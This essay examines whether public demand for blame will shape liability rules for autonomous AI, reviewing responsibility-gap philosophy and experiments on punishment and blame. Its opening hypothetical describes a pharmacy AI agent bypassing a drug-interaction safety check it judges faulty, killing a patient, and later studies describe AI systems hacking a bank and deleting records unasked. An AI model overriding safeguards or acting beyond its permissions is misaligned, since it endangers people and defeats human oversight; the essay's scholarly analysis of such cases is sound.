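# Will the demand for someone to blame shape liability rules for autonomous AI?

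## The argument that AI harm leaves nobody to punish

Liability rules determine who must pay for a harm and who may be punished for it. They were developed for harm that people cause, either directly or with tools they control. The rules fit autonomous AI systems badly, because these systems carry out long tasks with little human direction and can do serious damage even when the people who built, installed and used them all behaved reasonably. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have argued about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible in such cases, and about what happens when the public wants someone to blame and can't find anyone.

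In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain installs an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions, and one evening a pharmacist tells it to clear the backlog before morning. A safety check that warns of dangerous drug combinations is holding up several hundred prescriptions. Staff have overridden that warning forty times in the past month, each time correctly. The agent can see this in the logs, so it treats the check as faulty and bypasses it. One woman receives two drugs that together stop her heart. The firm that built the agent (the developer) had tested it at length and never seen it do anything similar. The pharmacy chain (the deployer) had followed the developer's instructions, and the pharmacist (the user) had made an ordinary request.

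### Paying the victim and punishing a culprit

The woman's family may want compensation, and may also want someone punished. Civil law deals with compensation, usually through negligence, which makes people liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. The family would have to show that somebody owed the woman a duty of care and failed to meet it. Courts often ask whether that person could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and this would be hard to show because nobody had seen the agent bypass a safety check before.

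Lawmakers have ways around this problem. Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of fault, so the family would need to show only that the agent caused the death. Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for the wrongs of another acting on its behalf, and a legislature could extend it to make the chain liable for its software as it is for its staff. Under either rule, the family could receive its money even if no person deserved blame.

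Criminal punishment, by contrast, usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*: intent, knowledge, recklessness or gross carelessness. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the same person causes the injury, deserves the blame, and has to pay damages and perhaps go to prison. In the pharmacy case, the agent caused the death, and none of the humans involved had a guilty mind.

### From lifts to war crimes

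Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that we may justly hold people responsible only for what they can control. The principle works well for ordinary machines, because an operating manual, whether written or implicit, transfers control from the maker to the operator. We hold someone who burns down his house with a candle responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because the user didn't agree to use a candle that could explode.

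Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The lift had been adjusting its own settings to the traffic in the building, and its maker could neither predict nor prevent what it did. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will make errors, and its designer has to permit them. Matthias concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which we cannot fairly hold any person or organisation responsible. He did not think giving up such machines was realistic.

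The lift retrained itself while in use, which an agent built on a language model need not do. But Matthias also described neural networks as black boxes, whose makers can test their behaviour but cannot read what they have stored, and that description fits the pharmacy agent. In a footnote, he conceded that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. Later critics took up this weakness in his argument.

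In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers who could be held responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. He rules out the programmers, provided they were not negligent, because they may have disclosed the risk and because an autonomous system can make choices they did not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a stronger candidate, because he accepts the risk of using the weapon, much as a gunner who fires long-range artillery accepts that a shell may land wide. But if the weapon really picks its own targets, the officer would be blamed for a choice he did not make. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because it cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.

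He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to be blamed. He concludes that deploying the weapons wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who is punished. He noted that armed forces already preferred to hold the officer responsible.

### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher turned from battlefield robots to everyday ones and asked what the public would want after they hurt someone. His six-step argument concerns the retributive motive, which is the wish to punish an offender because they deserve it, whatever good or harm the punishment does.

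1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people try to attach retributive blame to it, or to someone they think answerable for it. Many philosophers believe they are right to do so.
2. As robots spread, robots will cause more of these harms.
3. People will therefore look for robots, manufacturers or programmers to blame.
4. Neither the robots nor the humans behind them will be appropriate targets.
5. If people are looking for a target and no appropriate one exists, there is a retribution gap.
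6. The spread of robots will therefore open retribution gaps.

The argument depends mostly on the psychological claims it starts with. Danaher cites evidence that humans see agency even where there is none, that they will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the punishment more on the offender's blameworthiness than on its deterrent effect. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human offenders. For machines, he had a few studies of how people assign responsibility to robots, some of which found that people's judgments changed with how humanlike the robot looked.

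The prediction that robots will cause more harm requires little more than arithmetic, because a machine that is safer than a person at each task can still cause more deaths in total if it performs enough of them. Danaher mentions a robot that killed a worker in a German car factory in 2015.

Danaher gives two reasons why the humans behind the machine may not deserve the blame. A system that learns may behave in ways its makers neither intended nor recklessly ignored, which breaks the link between them and the harm. Even where some link remains, large teams build these systems, so each engineer bears only a small share of the blame, far out of proportion to a death. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to call building any highly autonomous machine reckless, since we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. He accepts that blaming the makers will sometimes be right, but argues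 that it gets harder as the machines become more autonomous.

A strict believer in retribution could object that nothing is missing, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserved. Danaher grants this. He uses "retribution gap" to mean a harm after which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it, and he worries about what people will do when that wish is frustrated.

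Danaher also thinks this gap is much harder to fill than a gap in compensation. A victim can use money whoever pays it, so strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund will do. On the retributive view, punishment has to fall on a person who deserves it, and a fund can't supply that person. Danaher doesn't expect penalties on companies to satisfy anyone either. He points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, there were loud calls for individual bankers to suffer, not just for their firms to pay fines. But this single episode is weak evidence for a general rule about corporate punishment.

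The most serious proposal Danaher considers comes from military law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their troops' crimes. If senior managers knew in advance that they would answer for their robots in the same way, they would take more care, and punishing them would look less arbitrary. Danaher sees three difficulties. First, the doctrine can itself offend people's sense of who deserves punishment. It did so in the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. Second, such a strict standard might delay machines that save lives. Third, some robots may come from scattered groups of developers who have no senior managers.

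If the gap stays open, Danaher predicts three consequences:

- **Scapegoating.** People will punish someone who does not deserve it. Prosecutors might stretch doctrines such as gross negligence to reach programmers, or manufacturers might design robots that attract blame away from the company.
- **Loss of confidence in the law.** Here Danaher relies on the legal scholar Paul Robinson and his co-authors, who hold that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. Courts that keep disappointing those intuitions lose trust, and some people may turn to vigilantism.
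- **An opening for non-retributive justice.** Harm without a culprit could unsettle the habit of retribution, and reformers who would rather reduce harm than repay it might get a better hearing.

The last two predictions are in tension. Danaher draws the prediction of lost confidence from writers who think intuitions about punishment are more or less fixed, and the prediction of an opening for reform from their critics, who think culture shapes those intuitions and can change them. Both predictions could come true for different people or at different times, but reform is less likely if the intuitions are hard to change.

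### Doubts about the gap

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is plainly to blame if it injures bystanders, even though she could not have predicted the particular accident. The theory would be absurd if autonomy excused even her. But if autonomy excuses only people who took proper care, the careless still face blame, damages and punishment, and so still have incentives to be careful. Königs allows that some gaps may remain but doubts that anyone has shown why they matter.

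The pharmacy case is an attempt to meet his challenge, but it depends heavily on its stipulations. A real court would ask why forty overridden warnings had alarmed no one and why the agent was able to bypass the check. It might well find carelessness, but probably only ordinary carelessness, and Danaher thinks retributive blame requires at least gross negligence. Königs notes that Danaher differs from other writers on this point. The difference matters a good deal for liability, because many cases fall between the carelessness that obliges a firm to pay and the carelessness that justifies prison. In those cases somebody is responsible but nobody deserves the punishment the family wants, so there can be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap.

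Königs also answers Danaher's worry about trust in the law. He suggests that courts can punish careless people as a deterrent, which may satisfy the public's desire for justice, and he sees no reason to cater to retributive desires beyond that. He offers no evidence on whether deterrent punishment would satisfy the public. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is a contradiction, like a calamity that nobody minds. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Königs treats public demand as an optional part of the definition, while in Danaher's version it is essential.

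Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. That may be right philosophically, but it would not console the family in the pharmacy case. When a death is blameless and people still want a culprit, there is what Danaher calls a retribution gap.

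Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean requiring them to explain themselves, which philosophers call answerability. According to the survey article *Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) holds that answerability can close some of the gaps that appear when we look only at blame. For example, the chain could be made to explain why its agent had such wide powers, even if none of its staff deserved punishment. *Responsibility Gaps* replies that an explanation does not obviously help where people feel a need for redress. Legal liability has the same limit, because people may still want to find someone truly responsible if the person who pays was not at fault.

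In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon trace much of this disagreement to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Some philosophers think it is facts about the person's control and knowledge, while others think it is our practices of resentment and blame. All the believers in a responsibility gap whom Oimann and Tollon examined held the first view. On the second view, steady public blame of AI companies would itself be evidence that those companies are responsible, as long as the blame is fitting.

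Steven Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts Danaher's account of what people feel but denies that these feelings justify retribution. He borrows an evolutionary argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, on which anger makes us feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer regardless of the consequences, but evolved because of its consequences, such as deterring people who might harm us. The feeling is therefore no evidence that punishment has value apart from what it achieves. Kraaijeveld concludes that nobody should act on retributive intuitions when a robot has done harm and there is no one to blame. He suggests that people can train themselves by rehearsing a plan to think that retribution is the wrong response whenever they hear of such a harm and cannot identify a culprit.

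Kraaijeveld's example of the danger comes from Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though the vans belonged to a different company, Waymo. He admits he cannot be certain retribution was the motive, and residents might have had other grievances against the vans. His philosophical argument is also narrower than it may seem. It doesn't count against punishment meant to deter. Nor will it reduce the demand for someone to blame unless a great many people take up the mental exercise, so a legislator facing an angry public gets little help from learning that the anger is poor evidence.

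Danaher has since come to see benefits in some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that when every option will do harm, it can be better to let a machine choose and spare a person the burden, even if nobody can then answer for the result.

### Three claims and four questions

The debate involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The psychological claim is that people want an individual culprit after a harm, and that a payment or a corporate fine will not satisfy them. The legal claim is that existing rules fail to provide such a culprit. The political claim is that this unmet demand then changes the rules.

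Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. People might be content to see a company pay. Prosecutors might charge somebody under old, broadly worded offences, even if that person hardly deserved it. A legislature might rewrite its rules after a disaster for reasons that have little to do with punishment, such as the cost of lawsuits. The political claim also goes further than Danaher, who predicted pressure on the law but did not say which rules would change, or whether any would.

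Four questions help apply these claims to particular cases, old or new: whom the public wanted to blame, whom the existing rules could hold responsible, whether the rules changed, and what happened to safety. Safety must be assessed separately because a law can punish whomever the public blames without making future patients safer.

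## Experiments on why people punish

The psychological claim is that people punish because an offender deserves it, and that they want the offender to be a person. There is much more experimental evidence for the first part than for the second.

To find out why people punish, psychologists describe an offence, change one detail and see whether participants change the punishment. Asking people directly isn't enough, because they tend to endorse every respectable reason at once. People who punish to give offenders what they deserve should care how bad the act was and why the offender did it, while people who punish to deter should care how many offenders get away with it. If the police catch few embezzlers, for example, each one they catch needs a heavier sentence to deter the others.

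### Seriousness, detection and danger

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, ran three studies of this kind on Princeton students. In the first, 336 students sentenced a man who had either embezzled from his employer or dumped toxic waste to raise his profits. Some read that the crime was easy to detect, others that it was very hard to detect. Other versions varied the embezzler's motive or how much publicity the case received. On a seven-point scale of severity, offenders less deserving of punishment got an average of 4.1 and those more deserving got 5.4, roughly the difference between several months in jail and slightly more than a year. Neither ease of detection nor publicity affected the sentences.

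The second study, with 329 students, made the contrasts sharper. The offender had either dumped waste for personal profit or embezzled to help underpaid workers in his company's overseas factories. The dumper got about a year and the embezzler three to four weeks. Detection and publicity again had no effect on the sentences, although other answers showed that the students had noticed both. The researchers then asked 96 of the students to sentence the same man twice more, once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. The desert sentences almost exactly matched the original ones (3.7 against 3.8). The deterrence sentences rose to 4.8 however easy the crime was to detect, so the students seem to have taken deterrence to mean more punishment for everyone.

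The third study, with 351 students, gives a fairly good answer to the objection that people might punish waste dumping harshly because society has more reason to deter a worse crime. The crime was always embezzlement, and only the motive changed: the money went either to the underpaid workers or into an offshore gambling account. The gambler got the heavier sentence, 6.7 against 5.3. Yet when the students rated how much effort the company should put into each goal, they gave prevention 5.5 and catching the culprit 4.2. They cared about preventing crime, but this had no visible effect on the sentence.

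People might also punish to keep a dangerous offender off the streets. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied how likely the offender was to reoffend, and this did not affect the sentences either. The exception was an offender whose violence was caused by a brain tumour, whom people sentenced with the aim of protecting the public. This is a difficulty for Danaher, because it suggests that people can stop seeking retribution when the cause of a harm is plainly not a culprit. But it is a single case, and the tumour fully explained the violence, so there was no employer or manufacturer to suspect.

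All of these offenders were individuals who meant to do wrong, and Carlsmith and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases. Most AI accidents will be more like product injuries, which researchers have studied in a separate group of experiments.

### Penalties that do no good

*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) starts from an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov (1993), who asked people to set penalties on companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had injured someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safe product. In another, it would make the company more likely to withdraw the product, which would leave less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. They also didn't lower the penalty when it couldn't affect anyone's behaviour because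 it was secret and the company was insured and about to close.

Baron and two other colleagues found something similar with hazardous waste. Their participants, who included judges and legislators, preferred making a company clean up its own waste, even if it threatened nobody, to spending the same money on far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

Schkade and colleagues tested the idea, held by some economists, that a firm should pay more to a victim who wins if it escapes payment for most of the harm it does. On this view, if only one victim in 100 collects, the firm should pay that victim 100 times the loss. The extra money is punitive damages, which a civil court awards on top of compensation. The researchers recruited 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, and gave each three cases: a medicine bottle falsely labelled childproof, a careless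 surgeon and a faulty steering system. In each case, the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation. The participants also read that victims in such situations collect in one case out of 100, one out of 10 or one out of 5.

Under the economists' rule, punitive damages should have been $19.8 million at the lowest of these rates and $800,000 at the highest. Jurors awarded an average of about $894,000 at the lowest rate and $1.01 million at the highest. (The researchers averaged on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of a few very large awards.) Awards were thus slightly higher at the highest rate, where the rule called for lower ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

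People who knew the theory also rejected its conclusions, so the jurors' unfamiliarity with it may not explain their responses. Of 84 University of Chicago law students who had encountered the theory, 84% disagreed with a judge who cancelled punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the victim was certain to be compensated anyway. Three quarters also rejected a plan to raise tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax inspectors there, though the researchers concede that part of the objection may have been to the plan's unequal treatment of taxpayers in two states. Teaching jurors the formula doesn't seem to work well either. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave such formulas to 353 jury-eligible citizens, and few arrived at the right figure. They tended to abandon the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer or a press report suggested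 a different sum.

### Firms that weigh safety against cost

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has also studied how jurors treat a company that calculated in advance whether a safety measure was worth its price. He had in mind real verdicts like one that *Corporate risk analysis* recounts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a car fire, partly because the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of burn injuries.

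*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises Viscusi's first experiment, with 489 jury-eligible citizens, and a sequel with 206. Each group read about a carmaker that had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. The courts had already compensated the victims' families, and only the company's reasoning differed between the groups.

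| What the company had done | Jurors favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought the risk insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the sum courts awarded | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | no lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by a staff engineer | 89% | $3 million |
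| Made an analysis, and explained that similar ones had led to safer designs | 76% | $1 million |

A company that valued a life at $3 million was right, by the regulator's standard, not to spend $4 million to save one. It still faced a median award ten times as high as a company that had never made that calculation.

Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that jurors felt they had to exceed. He had earlier blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was easy to foresee. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that hindsight bias fits badly, since all the jurors knew about the accident and only the company's reasoning varied. He thought some of the possible explanations pointed to a real conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

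The desert experiments suggest a simpler explanation: the jurors may have treated the analysis as evidence of a guilty mind, because a company that has calculated ten deaths knows about them, unlike one that thought the risk insignificant. That inference would be reasonable in many cases, but a bad one if the firm differed from others only in having analyzed the risk.

### Why accidents attract punishment

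Nobody in the pharmacy case wanted or expected a death, so a demand for punishment would need some other source. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) compared the effects of what a person wanted, what they believed, whether they caused the harm, and what happened. People judged whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's mental state. Kupfer et al. (2026) report in *Mental states* that these judgments depended chiefly on whether the person wanted harm and believed it would occur, and hardly at all on whether it did. Cushman found that blame and punishment depended both on the person's mental state and on whether they had caused a harmful result.

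Suppose two pharmacists at different branches give their AI agents the same hurried instruction, and a patient dies at only one branch. On Cushman's account, people would judge the two instructions about equally wrong, but would give a harsher punishment to the pharmacist whose patient died. An accident can therefore lead people to demand much more punishment than anyone's carelessness would explain.

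People treat companies similarly. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that mock jurors awarded much higher damages against a firm when the victim had suffered more. The researchers hold that harm strengthens the wish to punish without making the conduct seem more outrageous.

Cushman's finding applies only to people who caused the harm, however bad the accident, and their state of mind still counted. Autonomous agents weaken the causal link between a person and the harm, which is how Danaher's retribution gap could open.

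### Whether punishing a company is enough

Few of the mock jurors in the product cases hesitated to punish companies. People may even be harsher on a company than on a person. Valerie Hans and David Ermann tested this in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989). They told students about workers who fell ill after clearing a site that contained toxic waste. Some students read that a Mr Jones had hired the workers, others that the Jones Corporation had. The students judged the corporation more reckless and awarded higher damages against it. So evidence that people punish because they think wrongdoers deserve it does not by itself show that they need a human being to punish.

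People find it hard to turn their outrage into a sum of money. In the experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people largely agreed on how outrageous a firm's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. A dollar scale has no upper limit, so jurors have no reference point for which amount counts as severe.

The best evidence that corporate punishment leaves people dissatisfied comes from Simone Tang and Kurt Gray's *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*. The paper starts from two abilities that people look for in a mind, planning and feeling. Companies seem able to plan, which makes them easy to blame, but they don't seem able to feel, which may be why punishing them is often unsatisfying. Sparrow ruled out punishing an autonomous weapon for much the same reason.

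Tang and Gray's conference paper *CEOs Imbue Companies with Feelings, Enabling Atonement for Corporate Wrongs* (2017) also found that people were more satisfied with a company's punishment when its chief executive represented the company or was prominent in the story. This gives Danaher's doubts about corporate fines only limited support, because it compares companies with and without a prominent chief executive rather than fines with prison sentences. If a prominent chief executive is enough to make the punishment feel real, the law might satisfy much of the demand for someone to blame without convicting anybody.

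### From questionnaires to legislation

These answers are several steps removed from a change in the law. The participants had nothing at stake, and nobody who penalised a vaccine maker had to go without the vaccine. They were mostly American, and many were students. A small number of overlapping teams also ran most of the experiments, so the agreement among the results is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith and colleagues argue that educated students should be more inclined than other people to think about deterrence, in which case their results would overstate how much it matters to people in general. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the results hold in other countries.

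The jury studies have drawn the sharpest criticism. MacCoun notes that simulations can show a bias exists but cannot measure its size in real trials, where jurors deliberate together and both sides argue. Vidmar argues in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* that this research, including work by Sunstein and Viscusi, overreaches. Exxon paid for the Phoenix study, though the researchers say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions. Vidmar notes that Exxon cited such work in its own litigation.

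Judges and legislators also stand between the public and the law, and they may think differently. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors did. But the judges in Baron and Ritov's experiment, like most other people, set the same penalties whatever the consequences.

The reasons people give for punishing are poor predictors of the laws they will support. Supporters of the death penalty usually say that it deters murder, but in research that Carlsmith and colleagues cite, strong evidence that it doesn't deter left their support unchanged. In the Princeton studies, students who said they favoured deterrence were slightly more responsive to how easily a crime could be detected, but the effect was tiny compared with that of desert. Using nationally representative samples, Carlsmith (2008), in *On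 Justifying Punishment*, found that people supported laws built on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that people think about prevention when they consider a type of crime and about what the offender deserves when they consider one offender. If they are right, voters might accept a compensation fund or strict liability for AI while accidents are still hypothetical, but object to the same rule once a particular patient has died and nobody will be punished for it.

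## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI causes harm

Participants in the experiments on punishment could blame a person or a company. When an AI system causes the harm, people can also blame the machine. Sparrow expected people to resist the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Psychologists have since asked several thousand people about versions of that idea, and most of the results contradict his expectation.

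### A war crime without a human pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a version of Sparrow's case of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. A general sends out the aircraft, and the pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system that makes its own decisions for others. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility separately, to keep participants from calling the AI morally responsible when they meant only that it had dropped the bomb.

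Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whoever was flying. They held Woods more responsible than EMEX2, but still held EMEX2 responsible. Its average moral rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. The ratings of the human and the machine differed most in Germany, by 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 in Japan and 0.6 in the United States. These differences between countries were not statistically significant.

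In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible for EMEX2's crime than for Woods's. Americans and Germans did not clearly hold him responsible for what Woods did, whereas the Japanese held him responsible in both cases. These ratings contradict a passage in the paper that describes the general as partly excused when he works with a machine. The machine did reduce the blame on humans in a narrower sense, because the general was the only human left to blame when EMEX2 flew, and participants held him less responsible than they held Woods in the other version. The average responsibility rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

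Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher. They argue that if the public agreed with the philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps, the ratings for the machine and its commander should have been near the bottom of the scale. That is a fair argument about blame, but the survey had no question about whether anyone should be punished. It also did not mention a manufacturer, so it can't show whether people would have blamed the commander less if they could also have blamed a company.

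### How much the machine decides for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a civilian story in five experiments with British and American participants. In the story, an AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. The second experiment varied how much of the plan came from Brown, and participants rated how much each party was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

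| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The first version is a case of misuse, and the other two are cases of misalignment, in which the system does something its user never asked for. Once the AI had chosen the method, it made no difference whether it had also chosen the goal. In the last version, Brown gave no instruction. He had only told the system about his political ideas and his hope of funding a campaign, but participants still gave him a blame score of 49. This is some of the clearest evidence that people will blame a human who did almost nothing, though participants rated each party on a separate scale and a middling score may partly reflect uncertainty.

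Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI made the vague request for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown's blame score for that decision was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same one. The AI's score for making the request was 26, compared with Brown's earlier 50. People blame a machine for choosing to commit a crime, but they blame a human more for the same choice.

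Studies of driving have produced less consistent results. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, found that when a human and an automated system share the driving and both make mistakes, people blame the human more. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people took account of how difficult the situation was but still blamed automated cars more than human drivers. The two findings may be compatible, because the first concerns how people divide blame within one car and the second compares a car that drives itself with a car that a person drives. People may blame an automated system less when there is also a human driver to blame.

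That possibility matters because drivers who only supervise often can't intervene in time. Their minds wander during monotonous supervision, and a driver who has lost track of what the car is doing may not have time to recover when it suddenly fails. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Madeleine Elish calls the human in this position a moral crumple zone.

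### Adding the developer to the story

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the scenario. In the misuse version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave Brown a blame score of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the misalignment version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and participants blamed the developer about as much as in the misuse version.

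Adding the developer made little difference to the AI's score, but in the misalignment version it cut Brown's from 50 to 36. Brown's score fell even though Carro and Lagnado had also made him look worse, by having him go grocery shopping while the AI ran unsupervised.

They say that these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. That goes too far, since Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher were asking whom it is fair to blame, and the public's readiness to blame a developer doesn't answer that question. The developer had also behaved badly in both versions. The developer in the pharmacy case had tested its agent at length, and none of the five experiments included a developer like that. The experiments do suggest that people will look beyond the user and blame a company if they hear of something the company did wrong.

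The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a software tool that carried it out. When the hacking was the AI's idea, participants gave the tool a blame score of 79 and the model 70. Brown's score fell to 28, although he behaved just as he had in the version in which he scored 50. Participants rated everyone separately, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less, yet they blamed the user less when the story included more parties to blame. A lawyer defending the user would therefore have good reason to describe the system part by part.

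### Taking the AI off the list

A court cannot blame an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. To see how jurors might respond to this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of the following four stories. In each story, someone loses $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. None of the parties intended the harm.

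- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes recordings that imitate an influencer's voice and shares them online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that kidnappers have taken her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet, ignores its warning to see a doctor, and also fasts on the advice of the friend who got him the diet. He ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The system trains on it and reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
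- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking.

The jurors first learned a simplified version of the negligence test. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a check on the facts of both their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Counting one juror's judgment of one story as a verdict, jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts. They did so in nearly 40% of verdicts on the leaked manuscript and the data loss, where the deployer had helped cause the harm, and in 16% or fewer on the other two stories. One juror assigned the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the records without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately. Another assigned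 the AI 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Jurors who blamed the AI were not simply treating it as human. Nguyen and colleagues asked them to what extent everyday AI systems could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The jurors' answers barely correlated with how much fault they assigned to the AI, and two thirds said these systems felt nothing.

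In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. They were looking for blame leakage, in which blame first given to the AI ends up with the user or the victim instead of the deployer. To measure it, they defined a verdict without leakage in two ways.

Three jurors initially assigned the same shares of fault for the leaked manuscript, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. If the deployer absorbs the AI's whole share, its own rises to 55% and the victim's and user's shares stay the same. Alternatively, the AI's 15% can be divided among the victim, deployer and user in proportion to their existing shares. Those shares total 85%, so each is multiplied by 100/85.

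| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first verdict | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| AI's share spread in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| First juror, second verdict | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, second verdict | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The absolute measure of leakage is the total rise in the victim's and user's shares since the first verdict. It is zero for the first juror, 8 points for the second and 25 for the third. The third juror's figure is larger than the AI's original share because this juror also cut the deployer's share by 10 points. The proportional measure counts only what the victim and user receive beyond their proportional shares. On this measure, the second juror's leakage is zero apart from rounding, and the third's is about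 17 points, 13 of which go to the victim.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. This measure leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI, since they gave no proportions to preserve. The figures differ so much because many jurors did roughly what the second juror did. They scaled up the three parties' shares in proportion, or gave the deployer a little more than that but less than the AI's whole share. These verdicts count as leakage only by the absolute measure.

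Which figure matters depends on whether the law treats an AI system more like an employee or a bankrupt defendant. If it is like an employee, vicarious liability puts its whole share on the employer. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for all 64%. By that standard, nearly three quarters of the verdicts assigned the deployer too little liability. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, American law usually divides the missing share among the other parties in proportion to their fault, so a juror who does the same is only doing what the court would do. The 27% is therefore the better guide to how often jurors actively turned against the user or the victim.

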